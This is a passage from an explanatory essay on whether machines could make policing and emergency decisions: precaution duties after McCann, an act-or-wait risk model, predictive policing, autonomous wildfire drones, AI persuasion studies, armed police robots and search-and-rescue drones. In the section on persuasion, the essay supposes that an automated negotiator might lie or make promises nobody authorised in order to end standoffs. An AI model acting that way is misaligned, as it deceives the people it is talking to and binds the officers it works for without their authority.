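The European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to kill only when force is absolutely necessary, for example to defend someone from unlawful violence. In the last second before the soldiers fired, that test was easy to meet. Their rules let them fire without warning if any delay could lead to a death, and a soldier who is sure that a suspect has a detonator will see a threat in almost any hand movement. They had also heard that the IRA's equipment worked from a mile and a half away, so a suspect who walked away from the car seemed no less dangerous.

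Earlier decisions had put the soldiers in that position. If courts looked only at the moment of firing, a state could make almost any killing necessary through bad planning. The Court therefore examined the whole operation and asked whether the authorities had planned and controlled it to minimise the need for lethal force. On this reasoning, the duty of precaution applies to the people who choose the time and place, write the briefing and set the rules, as well as to whoever fires.

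Akkuş describes the case as the first in which the Court asserted this duty, and traces the duty through later judgments. In *Isayeva v. Russia*, the Court held that Russia had not taken the required care for civilians when it dropped heavy bombs on a Chechen village. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, about the 2004 siege of a school in Beslan, it condemned the use of tank cannon and flame-throwers where hostages were present. It also found that Russia had done too little in response to advance warnings of an attack. A state can therefore breach its duties by acting too late as well as too violently, so a state whose machine always waited could also be in breach.

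Akkuş argues that current law rules out autonomous weapons in policing, but concedes that a machine could satisfy the duty to choose proportionate weapons if it could identify permissible targets as well as a human. *McCann* suggests that this ability would not be enough to satisfy the duty of precaution. An armed drone in Gibraltar with flawless aim and the soldiers' own rules of engagement would probably have killed the same three people if its programmers had entered the briefing's assumptions as facts.

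One possible advantage of software is that it can carry an estimate, such as a hypothetical "70% likely", from one stage of an operation to the next without anyone treating it as certain. But a system that acts without a person must convert the estimate into a yes or no at some threshold, which somebody has to choose beforehand.

### Inputs, options and triggers

The decision about the man at the market depends on several kinds of information, and machines are much better at assessing some than others. A drone's camera can count the bystanders in the street, but not those behind a shop door. A dispatch system can already track where backup patrol cars are and estimate how long each would take to arrive. A map shows the exits, but it may not show that a trader has blocked one with a van.

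The suspect's intentions are hard to judge. If he looks over his shoulder, he may have noticed a plain-clothes officer, or he may be about to cross the road. An officer might know from a previous arrest that he panics when strangers come close, or might phone his sister and learn that he plans to hand himself in on Monday. A machine could use either fact if someone entered it, but could not get it from a camera.

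Police can act at once, wait for a better place, contain a suspect by closing off the streets around him, or withdraw and try another day. Each option changes the risks. Visible containment can frighten a calm suspect, and withdrawal removes the risk of a fight that day but leaves him free among the public. Police also need to be able to carry out the option they choose. In Gibraltar, a chief inspector had drawn up a plan to clear the area within 200 metres of the expected target, but nobody distributed it to the other officers. The soldiers, the police and the surveillance team shared an operations room but had separate means of communicating with their people on the ground.

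Officers can list in advance the events that would change an arrest plan. For example, they might decide to call off the arrest if the suspect goes into a school, act if he draws a gun, and close the exits if surveillance loses him for two minutes. A machine would probably be good at watching for these events, and better than an officer in the seventh hour of a shift, but it would be less reliable with an event that nobody had listed.

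According to the briefing in Gibraltar, the bombers would drive in at the last moment, on Monday night or Tuesday morning, but Savage parked on Sunday. His early arrival contradicted the forecast and fitted a blocking car better than a car bomb. It didn't prove that the Renault was empty, but it was a good reason to reopen the question. Continuous judgement means noticing that such a fact bears on an assumption made the night before. Software that tracks the suspect's position perfectly but never revises its estimate of what he is doing lacks that judgement.

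### A model of acting or waiting

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much can depend on one estimate. Assume for simplicity that violence during an arrest hurts everyone exposed to it. Suppose that arresting the man at the market has a 10% chance of turning violent, with five people exposed. If the police wait until he reaches a quiet place, the chance is still 10%, but only one person is exposed. However, waiting adds a probability *p* that he strikes first and harms four people.

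The expected number of people hurt is then:

- acting now: 0.10 × 5 = 0.5
- waiting: (0.10 × 1) + (*p* × 4) = 0.1 + 4*p*

Waiting is better when 0.1 + 4*p* is less than 0.5, which means when *p* is below 10%.

| Chance that he strikes first (*p*) | Expected number hurt if police wait | Expected number hurt if police act now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.5 | Wait |
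| 10% | 0.50 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.5 | Act now |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.5 | Act now |

The model includes the risk of the quiet arrest even if he strikes first, although that arrest may then never happen. Correcting for this replaces 0.1 with 0.1 × (1 − *p*) and raises the break-even point only from 10% to about 10.3%. Changing the number of people he would harm has a larger effect. If he would harm eight people instead of four, waiting is better only while *p* is below 5%.

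Better cameras would improve the count of five people at the market, and a good map might confirm that the road is quiet, but neither would supply *p*, the forecast of what one man will do in the next hour. He may not have decided yet. Two advisers who agree about everything else but put *p* at 5% and 15% will give opposite advice. A machine with the same sensors would have to get *p* from another source, perhaps records of earlier suspects. But when the police act at once, as they are most likely to do when they fear the worst, the records don't show what the suspect would have done if the police had waited.

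When officers estimate *p*, they can draw on information that a machine may lack, such as the call to the sister, but they learn from the same incomplete record. An officer who always moves in early, and whose arrests usually go quietly, will tend to think his judgement is sound, whether or not waiting would have been safer. In Gibraltar, experienced people with months of intelligence gave low odds to two things that both seem to have been true. This shows that experience and careful preparation don't guarantee a good estimate, though one operation can't show that officers in general are poor forecasters. To test its own officers, a police force could record their estimates and the software's before each operation, then compare both with what happened whenever the police chose to wait.

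The police can also make waiting less risky. Suppose officers follow the man closely enough to stop half of any attacks before anyone gets hurt. The expected harm from waiting then falls to 0.1 + 2*p*, and the break-even point doubles to 20%. Waiting is much safer when someone keeps watching and can step in, so it helps to keep reassessing the decision. A machine could do much of the watching, but stepping in might mean using force, which the next section covers.

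The model gives a bruise and a death the same weight and leaves out the chance that the suspect will escape altogether. It also doesn't specify who is at risk. On the empty road, the only person at risk may be the suspect, and the duty of precaution protects him too. All three people who died in Gibraltar were suspects.

### Predicting where crime will happen

Some police forces already use software to choose where to act. The software uses reports of past crimes to forecast which small areas are most likely to see another, and police send patrols there. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) compared an algorithm of this kind with crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The areas the algorithm picked had 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those the analysts picked. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the algorithm's forecasts reduced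 crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts' had no significant effect. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, which sold such software, so independent results matter more than usual.

*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no statistically significant fall in property crime in the Louisiana districts that used forecasts. The trial was small, and not all the districts followed the programme closely, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023) checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol's software produced for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Deterrence by patrols is unlikely to explain this, because a police captain told the reporters that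 the department had hardly used the forecasts.

The hit rate is low partly because, again, the events are rare. A burglary on a given block during a given shift is unlikely even in a high-crime neighbourhood. The data are also a problem, because the software is trained on recorded crime, and officers record more of some offences, such as drug possession, in the places where they patrol. If a forecast sends them back to the same streets, the extra offences they record there can seem to confirm it.

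Even an accurate forecast would be of little help in deciding whether to arrest someone. A patrol might use it to choose when to drive past a car park, say at nine in the evening, but the officers would still have to judge whether the man sitting in a parked car there is a thief, and whether to approach him while his daughter is in the back seat.

### Choosing the moment to fight a fire

Firefighting machines have come closer to choosing for themselves when to act. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, launched an $11 million wildfire contest in 2023. One of its two tracks asked teams to build systems that find a dangerous fire and put it out without human intervention. The systems had to put out the fire within ten minutes of ignition, anywhere in an area of 1,000 square kilometres, and leave decoy fires alone. *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026), by PG&E,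 the Californian power company that co-sponsored the contest, compares the area to San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose combined.

Three teams competed in the final in Alaska in June 2026. According to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), each system had to keep watch for eight hours, during which the organisers could light up to three fires. Dryad Networks, a German company, used solar-powered sensors that detect the gases from smouldering wood. An alert sent one drone to confirm and locate the fire with an infrared camera, and a second to drop water on it. AURA Foresight put cameras on raised platforms to look for smoke, then sent a drone to tell real fires from decoys. Anduril, an American defence company, combined a sensor tower with several kinds of aircraft, the last of which dropped balls of fire retardant.

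No team won the grand prize. Mouallem, in *How to win an XPRIZE*, reports from the site that Anduril failed to detect either of its first two test fires and had less than two hours left when it chose to try a third. XPRIZE still gave Anduril first place and $1.2 million, plus a $1 million bonus for accurate detection (XPRIZE, 2026). Dryad received $800,000 for demonstrating autonomy from start to finish, and AURA received $500,000 for detecting a fire within the ten-minute limit. Dryad Networks' *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) gives the company's time to detect and verify a fire as "12 minutes or less". Twelve minutes would exceed the limit before suppression began. Dryad still plans pilots in 2027 and sales in 2028.

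These teams struggled with sensing, speed and equipment, but not with deciding whether to wait. A small fire in dry forest usually grows, and a drone can carry only enough water for a small one, so the best moment to act is almost always the earliest. In the act-or-wait model, waiting exposes more people, and the answer no longer depends on a precise estimate of *p*. Seeing a drone may also prompt a suspect to run, hide or take a hostage, a risk that doesn't arise with a fire.

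Mistakes also do less harm. The decoys were campfires and barbecues, and a system that soaked one by mistake would have done little damage. XPRIZE also chose a remote site to reduce the hazards to people on the ground, and Mouallem notes that volunteers stood by to put out whatever the machines missed. Fires nearer to towns would bring back some of the difficulties of policing, such as residents on the roads and fire crews beneath the drones.

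The contest didn't test whether a machine could decide which natural fires to let burn, which requires judgement. XPRIZE wants to preserve beneficial wildfires, the ones that keep a forest healthy, but choosing them means forecasting the wind and weighing the forest against the houses beyond it. That is harder than telling a burning hillside from a barbecue. Still, engineers can light another test fire and check whether the machine puts it out, while police who arrest a man at the market can't find out what would have happened if they had waited to arrest him on the empty road.

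## Warning, persuading and using force

Police must try non-violent means before force, so officers who approach a suspect follow a graduated response. It starts with their presence, then moves to a warning and negotiation, then to less-lethal weapons such as electric-shock darts, and finally to firearms. Officers must also return to milder measures when the danger falls.

### From presence to firearms

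In the earlier example of the man with a knife in the supermarket car park, each step depends on a different fact about him.

Police confronting a man need to know whether he has noticed them and what he thinks they are about to do. An officer can step back to show that she isn't attacking. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes an American case in which a man, Rowe, kicked someone and stepped back, and the other person then came at him with a knife. Stepping back restored Rowe's right to defend himself, because it is widely understood as withdrawing from a fight. Robots have no equivalent gesture. In one study that Zhu and his colleagues cite, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a human more when the human approached slowly. The man may also be afraid of the robot, and Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard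 to Human Rights* (2025) warns that a weapon could mistake signs of that fear for threatening behaviour.

Whoever gives a warning has to judge whether the person has heard and understood the order, and has had time to obey it. Someone who is deaf, drunk, wearing headphones or unable to speak the language may not respond, and this looks like refusal. If one voice tells a man to drop his knife and another tells him to raise his hands, he may raise his hands while still holding the knife, which looks like the start of an attack. A machine could repeat the order in ten languages as often as needed, but it would still have to determine whether the person had understood it.

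In a negotiation, the police have to judge what the other person wants and whether he is closer to giving up. A single remark or a distant siren can undo an hour of progress. In Dallas in 2016, a gunman had been talking with negotiators for hours when he suddenly started firing again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016).

Whether an officer should fire a less-lethal weapon at a suspect with a knife depends on whether he is still dangerous at the instant it fires and how badly it could hurt him. He may drop the knife after the officer has decided to shoot, or a child may run in front of him. A shock that would only knock him over on grass could make him fall and crack his skull if he is standing by a kerb. Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, warned in 2014 that officers might rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to check whether they were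 using more force than they needed (Common Dreams, 2014).

Before shooting a suspect, officers must establish that he is about to kill or seriously injure someone and that nothing milder would stop him. If he is holding a knife and drops it, that danger may end in under a second, unless he has another knife or is bending down to pick up the first. Software could probably cancel a shot faster than an officer, but only if it recognised the falling object as the knife and not his phone.

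### Can a machine persuade?

Amnesty International argued that de-escalation takes human empathy, negotiating skill and an ability to respond to unpredictable situations, and that nobody could program a robot to de-escalate in line with international standards. Ten years later, Human Rights Watch argued more cautiously that an autonomous weapon has little prospect "at present" of defusing a standoff as a person could.

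AI systems are now very good at persuading people in typed conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI model. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

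| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The figure for AI's lead over the coached debaters compares them only with the AI in their own experiment. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The AI also persuaded more of the participants who started out against the proposal, with 48% supporting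 it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants talked to either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. Amnesty International may still be right that machines have no empathy, but apparently a persuader can do well without it if its messages seem empathetic.

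Much of the AI's advantage came from the speed and length of its messages. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a car park, nobody can deliver 300 words through a loudspeaker in an instant or expect a man with a knife to listen to them all, so a spoken negotiation would probably remove much of the AI's advantage. Still, if the result carried over to people in a crisis, matching champion debaters would be enough to refute the claim that nobody can automate persuasion.

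There is no evidence yet that AI's ability to persuade carries over to police standoffs. Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, had at most £1 at stake, and could walk away. They did not test the AI on people who were armed, terrified or intoxicated, and they note that experienced negotiators might do better than the humans they recruited. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, which may help to change someone's mind about a policy but seems a poor way to calm a drunk man who thinks the police are about to kill him. When the researchers surveyed participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this matters less in a standoff, where the effect only needs to last until the man is in handcuffs.

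Negotiators also make promises. A man may come out if he believes that nobody will shoot him and that he can telephone his daughter that night. Software could make these promises, but only someone with authority over the officers outside can ensure that they are kept. If a commander approved each offer before the software passed it on, a person would still be making the important decision. If the software made its own offers, the police would have to honour them or break promises made on their behalf.

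An automated negotiator could also lie. In the experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Software built only to end standoffs quickly might therefore learn to promise anything. Human negotiators can lie too, but lies from a system used across a whole country could damage trust in every later negotiation. Amnesty's claim is too strong for persuasion in general and remains untested for police negotiations. It is right about promises, but because of this risk to trust more than any lack of skill.

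### Do people obey robots?

Giving an order is simpler than negotiating, but it works only if the person takes the order seriously. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot supervising dull work, and 75% obeyed a human supervisor. Those under the robot also worked more slowly and less effectively.

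An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found no such gap. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński adapted Stanley Milgram's studies, in which an authority figure tells a volunteer to give electric shocks to someone in another room. The participants did not know that the supposed victim was an actor, according to Science in Poland. Twenty people took orders from a robot and twenty from a professor, and obedience was very high in both groups. With groups that small, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 12 percentage points like the one in the study of dull work.

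*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reviews other experiments, which had mixed results. In one, people more often complied with a robot security guard if they saw it as humanlike. In another, people were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot. Two studies of robots in authority reached opposite results. All of this is weak evidence about suspects, because laboratory volunteers have come to cooperate and lose little by obeying, while a suspect who puts down a knife may go to prison.

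McClurg's own experiment is closer to a police emergency. Men playing a school shooter had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as they could in a virtual copy of Columbine High School, the site of a mass shooting in 1999. Autonomous robots tried to interfere with 120 of the men, while another 30 faced no robot. The most effective robots predicted where the shooter was going, drove into his path, and used a siren, flashing lights and smoke. They reduced the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot.

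Adding the siren and lights to a robot that already got in the shooter's way made no clear difference, but adding smoke as well did. The siren and lights were the closest thing to a warning in the experiment, so the benefit seems to have come more from blocking the shooter's view than from making him heed the robot. The simulation also assumed that cameras had already identified the right person, which is hard to do. The simulated students and staff were programmed to hide three times out of four when alarmed, and otherwise to try to escape. In a real school, the smoke could hide the exits from children who were running away.

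### Who controlled the armed machines?

Companies have sold armed robots to police for years. Amnesty International listed several in 2015, including RiotBot, a Spanish riot-control robot shown with pepper-ball launchers. It also listed ShadowHawk, an American drone that could carry a shotgun or, according to press reports, a Taser. A sheriff's office in Texas had acquired a ShadowHawk by 2011, initially for surveillance. Its maker advertised a fully autonomous flight mode, but people still chose the targets and fired the weapons.

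The robot that police used to kill Micah Johnson in Dallas in 2016 was also remotely controlled. Johnson had shot dead five police officers and was holed up in a college building. *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* (Lester, 2018) reports that the police chief asked his tactical team for a plan that would keep everyone else out of Johnson's line of fire. The team used a four-wheeled bomb-disposal robot to carry an explosive close to him, and officers detonated it. In a statement included in 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says*, the police said that negotiation had failed and that they aimed to save the lives of officers and citizens.

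People chose the target, the weapon and the moment, so nobody can blame software for the decision. It is less clear whether the police could have waited. Johnson had indicated that there might be explosives in the building, which was a reason to act. But because the robot was expendable, the police might instead have used it to watch him or to carry something less deadly.

San Francisco tried to write a policy for such cases in advance. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022), the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November to let police use potentially lethal force with robots in extreme circumstances. Trained officers would control the robots remotely, and a robot could carry an explosive charge to breach a building or to incapacitate or disorient someone dangerous inside.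 The department classed this charge as an "intermediate force option", but moved it to a higher category if it caused serious injury or death. This illustrates the problem Heyns described, because officers have to decide whether an explosion is justified before they know which category it will fall into.

San Francisco's board of supervisors reversed its decision to allow police robots to use deadly force a week after making it, following protests and warnings about the militarisation of policing. The Associated Press article *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reports that the board voted unanimously to ban using robots for deadly force, but sent the question back to a committee. Nobody had proposed letting the robots decide, so the dispute was about whether police should kill by remote control at all.

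Schools have been the other main setting for such proposals. In June 2022, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon proposed a drone that would carry one of its electric-shock weapons and be controlled remotely by human operators. Most members of its AI ethics board resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. Campus Guardian Angel, another American company, has since offered schools drones that are kept in boxes on campus and can distract an attacker, fire pepper rounds at him or fly into him. Florida funded a trial for the 2025–26 school year. The company's pilots fly these drones from a remote control room, so they are not autonomous weapons either.

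McClurg's was the only one of these machines that chose its own movements against a person, and it existed only in virtual reality. The record of armed police robots can therefore show how people use remote weapons, but not how well an autonomous weapon would assess a threat.

### The human rights case against autonomous force

Without such a record, the case against autonomous weapons in policing rests largely on law and on arguments about what machines can do. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, makes this case in the most detail, arguing that autonomous weapons would have great difficulty meeting the tests of necessity, proportionality and last resort.

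On necessity, it points out that video software can look for a weapon but may miss the tone of voice or facial expression that shows whether the person carrying it means to use it. In a single frame, a man taking a kitchen knife home from the shop can look much like a man about to stab someone. This is a strong objection to existing systems, and the false alarms from gun detectors support it. It is weaker evidence that no machine could ever read people as well as an officer can, because that depends on future engineering.

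The argument about proportionality depends on what judgement requires. Human Rights Watch borrows a definition of judgement as the ability to reach reasonable conclusions from the available information, then says this requires human reason and reflection. But the definition doesn't mention humans, so whether a machine could meet it is an empirical question. Human Rights Watch also argues that compassion holds people back from killing, and that a machine would have no such inhibition. Some people hesitate to kill, but the soldiers in Gibraltar fired despite any inhibition they had, because they believed a bomb was about to go off.

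Demonstrations make all these judgements harder. Protesters may wear helmets or gas masks, or carry mock weapons as part of their message. If two people are fighting, the one throwing a punch when the camera turns may be defending himself. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. Human Rights Watch adds that the threat of such weapons could be enough to deter people from protesting. This harm could occur even if the machines made no mistakes, and a government that wanted to stop protests might welcome it.

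Human Rights Watch intends its argument about dignity to apply however much the technology improves. It argues that a killing can be wrong because of how the killer reached the decision, even if the outcome was lawful. Software that matches a person to a pattern does not understand what that person's life is worth or what their death would mean. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns separates whether machines can choose targets properly from whether they should. He writes about war, and concludes that fully autonomous weapons would be unacceptable even if they clearly outperformed human soldiers and could save many lives.

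### The case for machine restraint

The best argument for using machines is that they don't need to protect their own lives, which would remove one of the main reasons for shooting people. Officers may shoot to save themselves, and an officer facing a man with a knife has good reason to be afraid. A robot is property, and Zhu and colleagues note that it has no right of self-preservation in American law, and that someone who reasonably believes a robot is about to injure him may be justified in destroying it. If the man in the car park attacks a police robot and nobody else is near, the robot can let him damage it.

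Machines also don't panic. Heyns, who opposes full autonomy, accepts that machines might avoid mistakes and even atrocities that humans commit out of fear, fatigue or revenge. Human Rights Watch concedes that a machine would not react in fear or anger, and that police sometimes violate rights egregiously. A robot could wait behind a door for three hours without getting tired or feeling insulted by the suspect.

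This argument is convincing when only the machine is in danger, but much less so when the man is walking towards a shopper, because the robot then has to judge what he intends, and being calm doesn't help it do that. If it mistakes his phone for a gun, it will act on the mistake just as calmly, and other robots running the same software may repeat it. Someone also has to program the robot to let itself be destroyed rather than use force, and a police department that has paid a lot for it might prefer a different rule. An expendable machine can also make force easier to use, as it did in Dallas, where the police used one to kill a man without risking another officer.

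The argument from dignity is strongest when there is time to think. If a gunman is surrounded and nobody is in immediate danger, a person can consider the value of his life before deciding whether to kill him, and the police have little excuse for leaving that decision to software. But an officer may shoot almost by reflex if the gunman is about to fire into a classroom, and it is hard to see how that gives the gunman the careful consideration the argument requires. Heyns would still say that a human should decide. Someone whose priority is protecting the children might reasonably disagree, if there were good evidence that the machine could tell the gunman from a teacher holding a phone.

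Milder force raises fewer problems. A robot that blocks a corridor and releases smoke isn't deciding that anyone should die, so most of the objection from dignity doesn't apply. The robot could still choose the wrong person or trap people who are trying to escape, but trials with actors in a real building could measure much of that risk.

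## Searching for missing and trapped people

A search for a missing person usually involves no suspect and no force, and planners already use calculations for much of it. They divide a map into areas, estimate how likely the person is to be in each one, and send searchers where they have the best chance of finding the person. Software can do these calculations, steer a drone and scan its pictures. But many of the facts behind the first estimates come from people, and the calculations don't determine when to give up or how much danger the rescuers should accept.

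### The arithmetic of a search

The probability of detection is the chance that searchers who cover an area will notice the person if he is there. A common formula, which *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) uses in its examples, is

probability of detection = 1 − e^(−C)

C is the coverage, which equals sweep width times track length divided by area. Sweep width is the width of the strip a searcher can effectively check on each pass, so it is narrower in thick forest than on open grass. A drone with a sweep width of 50 metres that flies 20 kilometres over one square kilometre has a coverage of 0.05 × 20 ÷ 1 = 1, which gives a 63% chance of detection. Flying twice as far raises this only to 86%, because the formula accounts for passes that overlap and leave gaps elsewhere.

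The chance that a search succeeds is the probability that the person is in the area multiplied by the probability of detection. Take an invented case in which a lost walker is equally likely to be in a wood or on a moor. A search of the wood with C = 1 has a 0.5 × 0.63 ≈ 32% chance of finding him. If it finds nothing, either he was in the wood and the drone missed him (0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.18) or he was on the moor all along (0.5). Dividing each figure by their total gives the new probabilities:

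- wood: 0.18 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 27%
- moor: 0.50 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 73%

The next flight should search the moor, where the same effort has a 46% chance of success, compared with 17% for searching the wood again.

This updating can run without a human operator even when the target is moving. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) describes a drone that looks for people who have fallen overboard. The drone always heads for the spot where the person is most likely to be, and it lowers the probability for places where it has looked and seen nobody. At every step it also spreads some probability back into those places, because the person may have drifted there since.

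However, correct calculations cannot make up for a poor initial estimate of where the person is. Suppose a planner assigns an 80% probability to a missing walker being in a wood and 20% to his being on a moor of the same size, with a total coverage of 2 to share between them. The best split is about 1.7 for the wood and 0.3 for the moor, and the planner calculates a 71% chance of finding him. The real chance is 82% if he is in the wood but only 26% if he is on the moor. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow the method of *The true detection probability*, which shows that the planner's figure may never match the true one, however long the search goes on.

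### What people add to the map

Police build the first map largely from what they know about the missing person. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) draws on discussions with eight officers from five Virginia police agencies about how they search for people lost in towns. The officers first consider what type of person is missing. People with dementia tend to hide, for example behind a house or in a small room, or to keep walking along the pavement. Children usually stay near home or places they know, and water attracts them. Software could easily store such patterns as starting probabilities.

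The officers then adjust the plan for the individual. They rank the places that the person often visits, talks about or has been found in before, and much of this information comes from the family. Detectives typically have up to two hours to fill in the profile. They also learn to distrust some of what they hear, because witnesses confuse green with blue and purple with red. A drone that looked only for a green coat might miss the child if the coat was actually blue.

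In 2026, within hours of getting approval for its drone programme, the St. Louis police department used its drones to help look for a missing boy. Fernández reports that the drones checked several places the boy was known to visit or might have gone to, while officers searched elsewhere. An officer on the ground found him. The drones couldn't have detected from the air where the boy liked to go, so choosing where to send them required local knowledge.

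The drones may still have helped to find the boy. Each place they ruled out made the remaining places more likely and meant that an officer didn't have to go there. But this account comes from the police department, and we can't tell from a single search whether officers would have found him just as quickly without the drones.

Zhou and colleagues describe interviewing families as work that "cannot be delegated". Officers in their discussions saw robots as a help with the walking but not the interviewing. However, nobody in the study tried an automated interview, so the claim remains untested. Software could ask a mother what she and her missing son did last Sunday, and the question might remind her to mention the pond where he feeds the ducks. It is less clear whether she would tell a machine that he ran out after a family row.

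Clues found during the search also need interpretation, because different explanations call for different searches. A coat on a path may show that the missing man came this way, or it may belong to someone else. If it is his, he may have taken it off because he was warm, or because he was dangerously cold, since people with severe hypothermia sometimes undress.

*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) describes software built to make this kind of judgement. When a drone photographs an object, a language model describes it, rates its relevance to the missing person, proposes areas to search next, and determines whether to consult a human. In tests on ten simulated missions, some based on real searches, the software recognised 47 of 50 relevant clues and dismissed all ten irrelevant ones, including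 an old boot in a search for a three-year-old girl. Its failures included not identifying campfire smoke as a possible sign of a lost hiker.

A separate program then checked the proposed searches against a probability map. The map combined how far the missing person could have walked in the time elapsed, given slopes and rivers, and how strongly features such as trails and shorelines attract lost people. When the clue lay where the researchers expected the search to be active, the program approved 53% of the plans, referred 43% to a human and rejected the rest.

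The program approved more plans once the researchers let it update the map with the clue. This makes sense if the clue is genuine, but it also weakens the check. If the language model wrongly attributes a stranger's coat to the missing man, the map shifts towards the coat, and the program is more likely to approve a search beside it. A coat of the right size and colour dropped by another walker would be a better test than an old boot, which is easy to dismiss.

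### What search drones have found

Trees can hide people from a camera overhead. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) addressed this by combining thermal images from many points along a drone's flight, which blurs the leaves and makes a warm body on the ground stand out. The software found 93% of the people present, and 96% of its detections were correct. The second figure would probably be lower in a real search, where nearly all the images show nobody. Schedl and colleagues (2021) went on to build a drone that used this technique to search forests autonomously.

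Machines have so far had a smaller role in real rescues. In June 2026, two hikers failed to return from a walk in Australia's Snowy Mountains. According to Fire and Rescue NSW (2026), the fire service of New South Wales, a crew remotely piloted a drone while its AI software searched for them. The software spotted them in the bush after dark, and the drone's thermal camera zoomed in to confirm the find. DroneXL (2026) reports that they were about 500 metres off the track.

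The hikers also helped by shining a red light from a phone to attract the drone, and the crew spoke to them through its loudspeaker, according to Al Jazeera's *شاهد.. طائرة ذكاء اصطناعي تنقذ رجلين ضلا في جبال أستراليا خلال ساعات*. A fire service commander thought the technology had cut the rescue from days to hours. That may be right, but an unconscious person under a tree would have been much harder to find. The software also alerts its operators to vehicles, boats and moving animals, so a person has to decide which alerts matter.

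Software can detect very small signs of a missing person. Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old doctor, disappeared on Monviso in the Italian Alps in September 2024. PlanetSKI's *AI Used to Find Body of Missing Hiker* (2025) reports that rescuers used his phone data to narrow the search to the north face, which they could not safely reach on foot. The following July, two drones took about 2,600 photographs of the area in five hours. Newser's *AI Helps Rapidly Crack Yearlong Mystery in Alps* says the software flagged an unusual patch of red that same afternoon, whereas people might have needed weeks or months to check every picture. The red was his helmet, and a team recovered his body.

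The alpine rescue service had spent a year and a half improving the software's recognition of colours and shapes, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. That method is well suited to finding a red helmet on grey rock but not a grey jacket, which is a reason to keep people looking at some of the pictures.

Successful searches make the news more readily than failed ones. Shiner (2026) reports in *Firefighters use drone to find injured person in woods* that firefighters in Columbia, Missouri, used a drone in October 2026 to find someone who was lost and having a medical emergency. Trong-Johansen and Huse (2026) report in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* that Red Cross volunteers in Norway flew drones in almost 1,500 searches in 2025, but that figure does not measure how many people were found. To estimate how often drones succeed, rescue services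 would have to record every flight that missed someone who was there, including flights after which a walker or a dog found the person.

### A search that found nobody

False alarms hampered a long search in South Australia for four-year-old Gus Lamont, who disappeared from Oak Park Station, a remote sheep property, on 27 September 2025. Police called in a survey company, Working Drones Australia, which first used drones to look for body heat at night. But shrubs full of sand stayed warm after the ground had cooled, and they looked too much like people. The team gave up the night flights after a few attempts, according to *AI and Drones Search for Missing Boy Gus Lamont in South Australia*, an article from the news aggregator Head Topics.

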